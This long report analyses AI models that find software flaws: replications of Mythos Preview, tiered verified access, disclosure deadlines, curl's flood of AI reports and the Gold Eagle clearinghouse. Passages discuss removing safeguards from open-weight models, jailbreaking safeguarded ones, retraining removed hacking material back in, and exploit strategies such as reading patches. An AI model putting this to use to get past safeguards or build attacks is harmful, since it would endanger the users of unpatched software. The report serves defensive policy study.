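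Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports the best-known experiment, run by the security company AISLE. The researchers took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the faulty code, and asked small, cheap models to assess it. All eight models recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it fully and another, Kimi K2, partly, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

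These models had a lot of help. They were given the piece of code to examine, and choosing it is much of the work in a large program. The prompt for OpenBSD also told them to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around, which reveals much of the answer. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test with less help, in which five models were given the whole file and told to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries, and none gave a completely correct account of the OpenBSD flaw.

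At a reader's suggestion, AISLE also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Most still reported a vulnerability in at least one of three runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will find nearly every real flaw, but someone has to sort through the false alarms.

Other attempts got further with better models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* concludes that the abilities Anthropic wanted to restrict are already public. But in its tests on the OpenBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced it three times out of three and GPT-5.4 never did, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In August, *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, reported replicating the findings and discovering new zero-days with Opus 4.6,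 Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This is the most worrying result for anyone relying on a head start, because finding new flaws requires no hint from Anthropic. However, the replication and discoveries took a specialised workflow that a beginner wouldn't have.

Other models seem further behind Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws than at finding them. AISLE asked small models only to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The real exploit had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes through an opening of about 304 bytes, and Mythos Preview did this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Some suggested plausible alternatives, but nobody tested them. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness as Mythos Preview, and they found many of the same bugs but didn't join them into a working attack. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview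 took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 with one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

That essay also covers the most embarrassing result for Anthropic. Mythos scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and found one low-severity flaw, while other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. The essay attributes this to curl being small and unusually well checked. That seems reasonable given what happened with Firefox, and it suggests that the value of early access depends heavily on the software. The essay adds that AISLE sells a competing product and that Bruce Schneier, who had called the April announcement a PR play, apparently advises AISLE.

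Glasswing probably gave defenders little or no head start over skilled teams that only wanted to find flaws, but it did give them a meaningful one over attackers who also needed a model to build the exploit.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor in exploit-building ability lasted about three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models in this class within 6 to 12 months. But GPT-5.6 also came with safeguards, so an attacker needed a jailbreak to use its full ability.

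Open-weight models matter more for this estimate because attackers can remove their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute put their lag at four to seven months, but it seems to vary with the task. By July, Kimi K3 was not far behind the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but much further behind on ExploitBench.

Four months is about 120 days, which is longer than either repair time in the example. If defenders reported a flaw in the first two weeks, it would therefore be closed on most systems before open-weight models caught up, even with the slower installation. If they reported it on day 90, it would stay open for 29 days after those models caught up with 45-day installation, or 71 days with 87-day installation. A four-month head start therefore helps mainly with flaws that defenders find early. A seven-month lag would be long enough to finish either repair, even for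 the flaw reported on day 90.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, has tried to limit what attackers gain from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain, presumably because most of the improvement came from better general coding and reasoning. Anyone with the model's files could also try to train the missing material back in.

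Moonshot published those files on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That was 211 days, or about seven months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. We can't tell from the 81% whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. But a jump from 33% to 81% between two versions is a good reason not to assume defenders will have seven months next time.

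### Verified access for security professionals

Glasswing admitted organisations one by one. *Verified access* is meant to reach more people. Security professionals who prove their identity get a model that refuses less of their work. They need this because Anthropic's public models block most security work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. In October, the company merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

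| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None set |

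An independent researcher applying for Defense access shows a passport or other photo ID and describes the work. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must supply much more, including proof of a security programme (such as a recognised certificate) and evidence of the team's skill. It must also run background checks and control the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

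A stolen Red Team login would give a criminal a strong model with fewer safeguards, so accounts need a login method that resists phishing, and any access keys for software must change at least every seven days. Anthropic generally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. In every tier, it forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

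OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes both companies as converging on selective access, which lets them sell their best hacking models while controlling who uses them. Two suppliers help defenders somewhat, because a team that one company rejects can apply to the other. Palo Alto Networks has used OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside Anthropic's models.

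### Large American firms first

The obvious complaint about staged access is that it favours companies that are already strong. All eleven launch partners are American, and most are very large. Anthropic's preference for organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people almost automatically excludes a rural hospital or a town's water company. Axios' "kingmakers" objection is that an AI company helps decide which security firms get early access, and those firms can then offer customers something their rivals can't.

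Anthropic's selection makes sense if the aim is to remove as many dangerous flaws as possible in a few weeks. A hospital runs the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so it benefits when Mozilla or Microsoft fixes them. It benefits much less if its weak point is a specialised medical device whose maker never got access. The hospital also has to install the patches, and a small one with a single overworked technician may do so late. Many new patches at once could put that hospital at greater risk for a while, because each patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw the hospital still has.

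The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, but raised the total to only about 200. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Giving them all direct access would make it much harder to keep the model from attackers.

In August the company started working on a way around this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes building the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers get output such as suggested patches or warnings, but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This seems the most promising answer for small organisations, since they don't need an in-house expert or have to apply to Anthropic. They would still need someone to check and install the patches.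 The company's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October, sends engineers to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. That helps with the shortage of people, although it came six months after the first partners got the model.

The replies are weaker for allies, because their access depends on the US government. Anthropic hasn't shut them out, since organisations in more than 15 countries joined in June, and NATO and ENISA reportedly had access. But the US government left allies out when it first let Mythos 5 return in June, and it now helps review every applicant for the Specialized tier. A European grid operator could meet all of Anthropic's published conditions and still lose the model for reasons unrelated to its own security.

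In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose the members instead of a company that sells the model. To give allies dependable access, it would also need authority over American export decisions, which the US government is unlikely to give up.

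## Do disclosure deadlines still work when AI finds the flaws?

Early access to a model gives defenders a list of flaws, but attackers could exploit each one until somebody fixes it. To limit the wait, most security researchers give the software's maker a deadline, after which they publish what they found. In November 2026 Google's flaw-hunting team and Anthropic both said they would cut their deadlines from 90 days to 30, in Anthropic's case only for serious flaws. They said AI has made flaws less likely to stay secret. The change will help if patch writers can work faster, but many already get more reports than they can handle.

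### Why finders set deadlines

If a finder reports a flaw only to the software's maker, the maker can delay fixing it. Repairs cost money, most of the damage from an attack falls on customers, and customers who don't know about a flaw can't demand a patch or switch to a competitor. If the finder publishes immediately, customers can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature, but attackers get the details before there is a patch. A disclosure deadline gives the maker a limited period of secrecy in which to finish a patch.

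A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company that fears bad publicity. It makes less sense for volunteers, who have no sales to lose and can't hire anyone. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, explains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that its maintainers have no legal duty to fix it. They fix flaws anyway, to protect users and the project's reputation, and because some of them sell support to companies. A deadline adds little to these motives and doesn't increase the hours they can work.

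### What publication does to makers and attackers

The best-known research on disclosure comes from the economist Ashish Arora and his colleagues. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) tests whether publishing a flaw makes vendors more likely to release a patch and attackers more likely to exploit the flaw.

Evidence suggests that publishing flaws makes vendors more likely to patch them, and to do so sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports from the people who find flaws to the vendors. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of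 how open-source projects handle secret fixes, cites a similar estimate of 35 days. The 2006 paper also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and that open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software.

These figures are about twenty years old, and finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish early. If they favor flaws that are easy to fix, the true effect is smaller. The 29 days also measure the effect of actual publication, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of it. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, which Arora and colleagues think may reflect its good communication and analysis. If so, a competent go-between can speed up repairs without publishing anything.

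Publication also helps attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, summarises research showing that disclosure and patch releases both increase attacks in the short run, and that attacks come earlier in a flaw's life. The study itself separates zero-day exploitation, where the first evidence of an attack dates from the day of publication or earlier, from n-day exploitation, where attackers respond to the publication within a set number of days. A shorter deadline could reduce zero-day attacks while increasing n-day attacks, so judging whether the new deadlines work will require counting both.

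### How a patch gives the flaw away

A security patch is often a few lines that add a missing check. In the OpenBSD flaw from April, the program checked the end of a range of data but not the start. Anyone who reads the patch can see that the old version doesn't check the start, and can try sending it a bad value.

With open-source software, attackers may not have to wait for a release. Maintainers usually add a fix to the public code first, and users get it days or weeks later in the next version. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) measured how much this helped an attacker who wanted to break into Firefox. The attacker could pick out the code changes most likely to be security fixes without an AI model that understood the code, by using features such as each change's description and what the bug tracker leaked about security patches. Doing so could have increased the total time in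 which Firefox 3 was vulnerable by 260 days, or 9.4 times the baseline. For Firefox 3.5 the factor was 10.1.

Keeping the discussion of a fix private doesn't solve this. *The Sound of Silence* describes how outsiders can use a project's public development records to identify changes that came through a secret channel. It also cites a study of open-source projects in which developers had committed 70% of security patches to the code before anyone disclosed the flaw. This is hard to avoid because coordinated disclosure requires the patch to exist before the announcement.

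AI makes it much quicker to turn a clue about a flaw into an exploit, so the traditional period of secrecy protects users less, as Anil Madhavapeddy argues in an article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Natalie Silvanovich of Google goes further in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), calling it a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption that attackers need no time at all between seeing a patch and exploiting the flaw.

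### The deadlines in late 2026

Silvanovich works for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software. From 2021 the team gave makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and then allowed 30 days for users to install the patch. On 13 November 2026 it switched to publishing a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. If a maker releases a patch on day 80, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 110. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

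Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set shorter time limits for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The table compares these policies with OpenAI's.

| Finder | Time from report to publication | Wait after a patch | Flaw already under attack | Maker doesn't reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | None | Follows a separate Google policy | Same deadline |
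| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 30 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days | 7 days | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | No fixed time | May publish without consent | May publish without consent |

All three make an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, because secrecy then mostly keeps the victims uninformed. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is actively working on such a flaw may get a second week. For other flaws, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic contacts a coordinator and publishes when the ordinary deadline expires.

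The three differ on what should happen after a patch. Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait because it thinks the delay creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the fix. A skilled attacker with a good model probably gains little from the details, but a less capable one may still need them, so Anthropic's wait should do some good. But during the wait, defenders who can't install the patch yet also lack information they could use to detect an attack.

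Anthropic's text is confusing about when the company will share details of a flaw. It aims to share them after its deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first, but also to wait 30 days after the patch. VulnCheck, a security firm, complained about similar wording in June. Anthropic most likely means that it will publish a short notice first and the technical account later.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publishing flaws. The company usually publishes only with the consent of the software's maker, but it can publish without consent if the maker is unreachable or seems unlikely to act. It can also report a flaw to government bodies such as CISA.

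### Deadlines that the finder doesn't enforce

A deadline puts pressure on a maker only if the finder is prepared to publish. Outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic is. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that they haven't been changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that the company dates each entry in this public ledger when adding it, and that the project's name appears when the disclosure window closes.

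In June VulnCheck searched the ledger for late disclosures. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still held high- and critical-severity reports more than 90 days old, but didn't say how many. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. As Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

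Anthropic had good reason to hesitate, since publishing a serious flaw in unpatched software could hurt the people who run it. But maintainers can now see that the old deadline was flexible in practice, and some may expect the new one to be flexible too.

The new deadlines may also cover fewer reports than they appear to. They don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. Zorz reports that Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to these findings.

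### Anthropic's open-source scan

The best evidence on how maintainers cope with AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic's scan of more than a thousand open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

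The model was therefore much better at finding real flaws than at judging how serious they were. Anthropic multiplied 62.4% by 6,202 to estimate that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes unchecked findings are as likely to be serious flaws as checked ones, which may be too optimistic if reviewers started with the most convincing.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. The 530 aren't a simple subset of the 1,094, because Anthropic sent some reports straight to maintainers who had asked for them, with no outside check and only the model's own severity rating. Up to 175 of the 530 may have been reported this way.

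The 14% figure probably understates how fast maintainers were, because the count came early and likely missed some fixes. Ten of the 75 known patches had no public advisory, and Anthropic has to search for such patches itself, using Claude.

Anthropic's two-week average for writing a patch, by contrast, may be too low. Anthropic probably calculated it from flaws that already had a patch, which would leave out the slow repairs still under way. With 86% of the reports unpatched, the real average could be much longer. If so, the earlier 30-day example, which assumes that maintainers need 14 days, underestimates the exposure that remains.

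Anthropic's most recent public count is from 2 November and covers flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings, all severities |
| --- | --- |
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. That rate can't be compared directly with May's 14%, which covers only serious flaws, because maintainers have more reason to fix those first. VulnCheck's lower count of 217 fixed findings probably includes only those visible in the ledger, since Anthropic hides most information about a flaw until its window closes. Measuring either count of fixes against all 37,966 findings would be unfair to maintainers, who had never heard about most of them.

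The figures have other weaknesses. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without being checked by an outside firm, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. The confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because users can't normally reach the faulty code. Three of the November totals were lower than October's because Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates. "Patched" means only that the project has written a fix, which users may not have installed.

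### How curl went from bad reports to too many good ones

Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports when they asked Anthropic to slow down in the spring. The best-known case is curl, which began paying a *bug bounty*, a reward for each confirmed flaw, in 2019 and had spent over $100,000 on 87 vulnerabilities by early 2026. The share of submissions that described real flaws fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in convincing AI-written reports of invented flaws. A maintainer may need hours to disprove a report that took almost no effort to produce.

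Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. A form that asked people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, but then they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

By April, junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good, with 15–16% describing real vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have deterred people who only wanted money, but better models were probably the main reason, since maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. But the volume of reports had doubled from 2025, and Stenberg now had to take nearly all of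 them seriously.

The curl project took a break from vulnerability reports in July, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), and began accepting them again on 3 August. A researcher who reported a flaw on 30 June with a 30-day deadline could have published it before the maintainers came back.

On 26 October, curl, which at one point was receiving about ten reports a day, stopped keeping minor flaws secret. People must now report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical flaws stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but sees no way to avoid it. The risk seems acceptable for curl because over 90% of its submissions in recent years turned out to be below high severity, but it would be greater for a project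 with more serious flaws.

Early results are encouraging. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of 21 November 2026 reports that curl had accepted code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, and that the public reports gave newcomers more ways to start. AI tools had also helped many of these newcomers, so the new policy explains only part of the increase. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's changes.

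In the same period curl joined OSS Scanner. Mythos had found only one low-severity flaw in the program in the spring, but Anthropic later reported a high-severity one, and Stenberg's letter of 14 November gives this as the reason for joining. On 5 November the project received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg sets out what the maintainers made of them:

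- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- three weren't bugs at all;
- one had the problem backwards, and the suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, but only 11% described a security problem. curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low share. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. The maintainers worked fast and had dealt with all but eleven of the bugs by 18 November, but this took time they could have spent on other work. When 25 more findings arrived in early December, all rated low, the team already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce. It put the new findings off until after its next release, according to Stenberg's letter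 of 5 December.

Mozilla, which has paid engineers, by contrast welcomed a large number of findings. Anthropic recalls that while its researchers were still checking Firefox crashes one by one, Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk. A single deadline for all organisations doesn't account for the fact that the number of reports one finds useful can be unmanageable for another.

### The case for 30 days

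Anthropic and Project Zero both argue that attackers are now more likely to find a flaw even if it is kept secret, because a bug that one model can find can also be found by another. Anthropic says it sees more of this *rediscovery* as models improve, but gives no figure. curl's experience supports the argument to some extent, since people using AI tools now send the project detailed reports that duplicate one another.

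How much this matters depends on the rediscovery rate and on how makers react. Suppose makers would fix 50 of 100 flaws within 30 days and the other 50, the slow flaws, on day 90. Let r be the chance that attackers independently find a given flaw in a month. Under a 90-day deadline, attackers find a share of 1 − (1 − r)² of the slow flaws between day 30 and day 90. Under a 30-day deadline, the finder publishes every slow flaw that the maker hasn't fixed by day 30.

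| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Slow flaws attackers find under a 90-day deadline | Slow flaws makers must fix early for 30 days to expose fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | About 5 of 50 | More than 45 |
| 30% | About 25 of 50 | More than 25 |

A shorter deadline has to speed up almost every slow maker to be worthwhile when rediscovery is rare, but only half of them when it's common. The example slightly understates the case for long deadlines, because a flaw that attackers discover on day 80 is exposed for only ten days, while one published on day 30 is exposed for sixty. It also leaves out customers who could protect themselves after publication. Still, the rediscovery rate seems to be the most important number in this debate, and neither company has published it.

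Project Zero also has a practical reason for a simple rule. It now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can't negotiate with the maker over whether each one is properly fixed. Both sides can automate a fixed disclosure date, and it requires no negotiation.

### The case for more time

Some patches are hard to write. *Talos* (2017) found that software makers took an average of about a month and a half to release a patch. For the eight flaws whose patches took more than a day to create, 89% of the time went into writing the patch rather than assessing the report or testing the result. One flaw in the file-transfer program ProFTPD took five attempts to patch, the last of them 96 days after the first. AI can shorten this work, but curl's maintainers still had to write most of their fixes themselves.

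Fix times also vary a lot. *The Sound of Silence* cites a study of six projects that took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw, although they fixed almost half within a week. A 30-day deadline would therefore mainly affect the slower fixes, which may be slow because they are difficult.

The makers that Project Zero consulted also warned that they might fix the flaws it reported ahead of more dangerous ones that came without a deadline. If they couldn't meet the deadline at all, they said, they might stop trying. In response, Silvanovich phased in the change over more than a year. Anthropic's timetable seems harder to justify, because it allows about six weeks between the announcement and the new rule, and many of its reports go to volunteers.

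But extra time doesn't help a project that is permanently overloaded. Suppose it can handle five reports a week and receives ten. After a month, new reports wait about a month for their turn, so they miss a 30-day deadline before anyone starts work on them. With a 90-day deadline, the same thing happens after three months. The project needs fewer reports or more people, or it has to stop treating minor flaws as secrets, as curl did.

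### The case for flexibility

A finder could instead vary the deadline with the flaw. Anthropic varies it by severity, and says it will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. This is sensible, because 30 days may be plenty for a web browser that updates itself but far too short for the software in a power station.

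Silvanovich objects that severity is a poor basis for a deadline, because it affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the harm matters too, and overworked maintainers need a way to choose which flaws to fix first. A stronger objection is that people disagree about severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who downgrades a flaw from high to medium could get 45 days instead of 30.

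OpenAI's approach is the most flexible and lets it adapt to each project. But a software maker without a deadline can delay a fix, which is the problem deadlines are supposed to solve, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has waited too long.

Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. This avoids overwhelming volunteers, but the disclosure deadline for each flaw starts only when the report arrives. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. While a bug waits, the software's maker doesn't know to fix it, and an attacker with a similar model could find it. A central clearinghouse, such as the US government's Gold Eagle, may be part of the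 solution if it can remove duplicates and pass on the worst flaws first.

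## Can a central clearinghouse handle the reports?

A clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from many finders, removes the duplicates, ranks the rest and passes them to the people who can fix them. The US government launched one, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. Some of its critics think the job is worth doing but doubt that Gold Eagle has enough analysts to do it, that companies will trust it with unpatched flaws, and that overworked maintainers can act on the reports it sends.

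### How a report gets through

Section 2(d) of the June executive order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse opened 12 days late. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it and that CISA and the Pentagon contribute. At the launch, the administration had not said who would oversee daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

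Gold Eagle works with an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). This is a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. The same institute runs the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts have been passing reports from finders to software makers for decades. A report goes through four steps:

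1. Someone reports a flaw. CISA asks people with an ordinary report to keep using VINCE and offers Gold Eagle for large numbers of AI findings, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that VINCE accepts anonymous reports.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks the AI findings and removes duplicates.
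3. Findings that meet the requirements of CISA's disclosure programme become cases in VINCE, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes.
4. Analysts at CERT/CC decide whether to coordinate the case. If they do, they bring the finder and the affected makers together to work on a fix.

Public accounts differ on the order of the steps. According to *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by another law firm, Steptoe, reports go first to VINCE and then to Gold Eagle for sorting. In either order, CERT/CC staff handle the reports after the software does.

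Coordination is most useful when one flaw affects many products. Someone who finds a flaw in Firefox can tell Mozilla, but no finder could list every company that had built wolfSSL into a product. A coordinator can contact many makers at once and agree on a single publication date, so that the first company to patch doesn't reveal the flaw while the others are still vulnerable. According to CyberScoop, CISA and private companies took months in 2021 to find and fix the software affected by the flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into many commercial products.

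In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. By early December, nearly five months later, the agencies had published no figures on how many reports had arrived, how many were duplicates, how long reports waited or how many led to a patch. Katie Moussouris, the Luta Security chief executive who had criticised the Fable 5 shutdown, warned in August that without a baseline "nobody will ever know if this helped".

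Gold Eagle also has no power to compel anyone. A researcher can bypass it and report a flaw directly to the maintainer, a software maker can leave the flaw unfixed, and a power company can decline to install the patch. Government engineers can help with a repair, and a call from CISA may get a software maker's attention.

### A queue that outgrows its analysts

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each month and the analysts can handle 400, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by 600 a month, so a report that arrives after t months waits behind 600t others, which take 600t ÷ 400 = 1.5t months to clear.

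| Report arrives at the end of | Reports ahead of it | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 1 | 600 | 45 days |
| Month 2 | 1,200 | 90 days |
| Month 3 | 1,800 | 135 days |
| Month 6 | 3,600 | 270 days |
| Month 12 | 7,200 | 540 days |

Reports that arrive after the second month wait more than 90 days, the traditional disclosure deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, like the one Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January, reports that arrive after the first 20 days will miss the deadline. Whoever found the flaw could then publish it before an analyst has opened the report.

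Removing duplicates helps a great deal. If Gold Eagle's software could discard 400 of the 1,000 monthly reports, the analysts would have 600 to review, the backlog would grow by 200 a month instead of 600, and the wait wouldn't reach 90 days until the end of the sixth month. Discarding 600 would stop the backlog from growing. Hiring enough analysts to handle all 1,000 would also stop it, but would cost more.

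The software could also put the worst flaws first. If 100 of the 1,000 reports described dangerous flaws and the software recognised them all, the analysts could deal with those first. But AI isn't yet very good at this. Human reviewers confirmed only 62% of Mythos Preview's high and critical ratings, so more than a third of the reports sorted as urgent this way wouldn't be urgent. The analysts would still be much better off than if they took reports in order of arrival.

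The example is invented, because nobody has published CERT/CC's real capacity. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre "is not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size", and the publication warns that reports could wait weeks or months for a review. One company could create a large backlog by itself. On 2 November Anthropic still had 4,147 confirmed findings that it hadn't reported. Analysts who could handle 400 a month would need more than ten months to review them, less any time saved on duplicates.

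Even a well-staffed clearinghouse might only shift the backlog to the maintainers. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck, and notes that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs in Anthropic's public figures had been patched at the time. By November, maintainers had still patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Confirmed, ranked reports save maintainers time they would spend on bad ones, but someone still has to write and test each fix. The White House promises a team of government and industry engineers to help with this, but hasn't published the team's size, which would be a better guide to Gold Eagle's prospects than the capacity of its software.

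### The public lists of flaws

Reports that lead to a published flaw add to the work of two older programmes. One is the CVE list of known flaws, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with money from CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute. The list still covers new flaws, including the one in wolfSSL, but software makers worldwide depend on a list funded by one American contract.

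The list is also growing fast, gaining about 48,000 entries in 2025, up from about 40,000 the year before. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026. Many of these were probably in companies' internal software, which doesn't normally get CVE numbers, but if even a third needed one, they would add almost another year's worth of entries.

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details such as severity scores and affected products to entries from the CVE list. The database fell badly behind in early 2024. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), NIST now adds these details to only some entries. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, blamed cuts to federal staff and funding. He also said CISA was sending out fewer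 alerts.

The missing details matter because many organisations use scanning programs instead of reading the entries. These programs compare the list of affected products with what is installed on the organisation's machines. If a program relies on the NVD and the entry has no product list, it may miss the flaw, and the organisation may not know to install the patch. Security companies sell their own versions of this data, which a large bank can probably afford, but a town's water company is more likely to depend on the free version.

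NIST is short of staff and can reasonably concentrate on the most important flaws, but it has to identify them correctly. If Gold Eagle works, it could help by passing on its own severity ratings and product lists. Faster publication alone would only add more entries without details.

### Three industry schemes

In the weeks before and after the order, companies set up their own ways of dealing with the flood. Moussouris describes three that overlap with Gold Eagle:

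- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates disclosure.
- Athena, from the software security firm Chainguard, organises findings.
- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, sells fixes.

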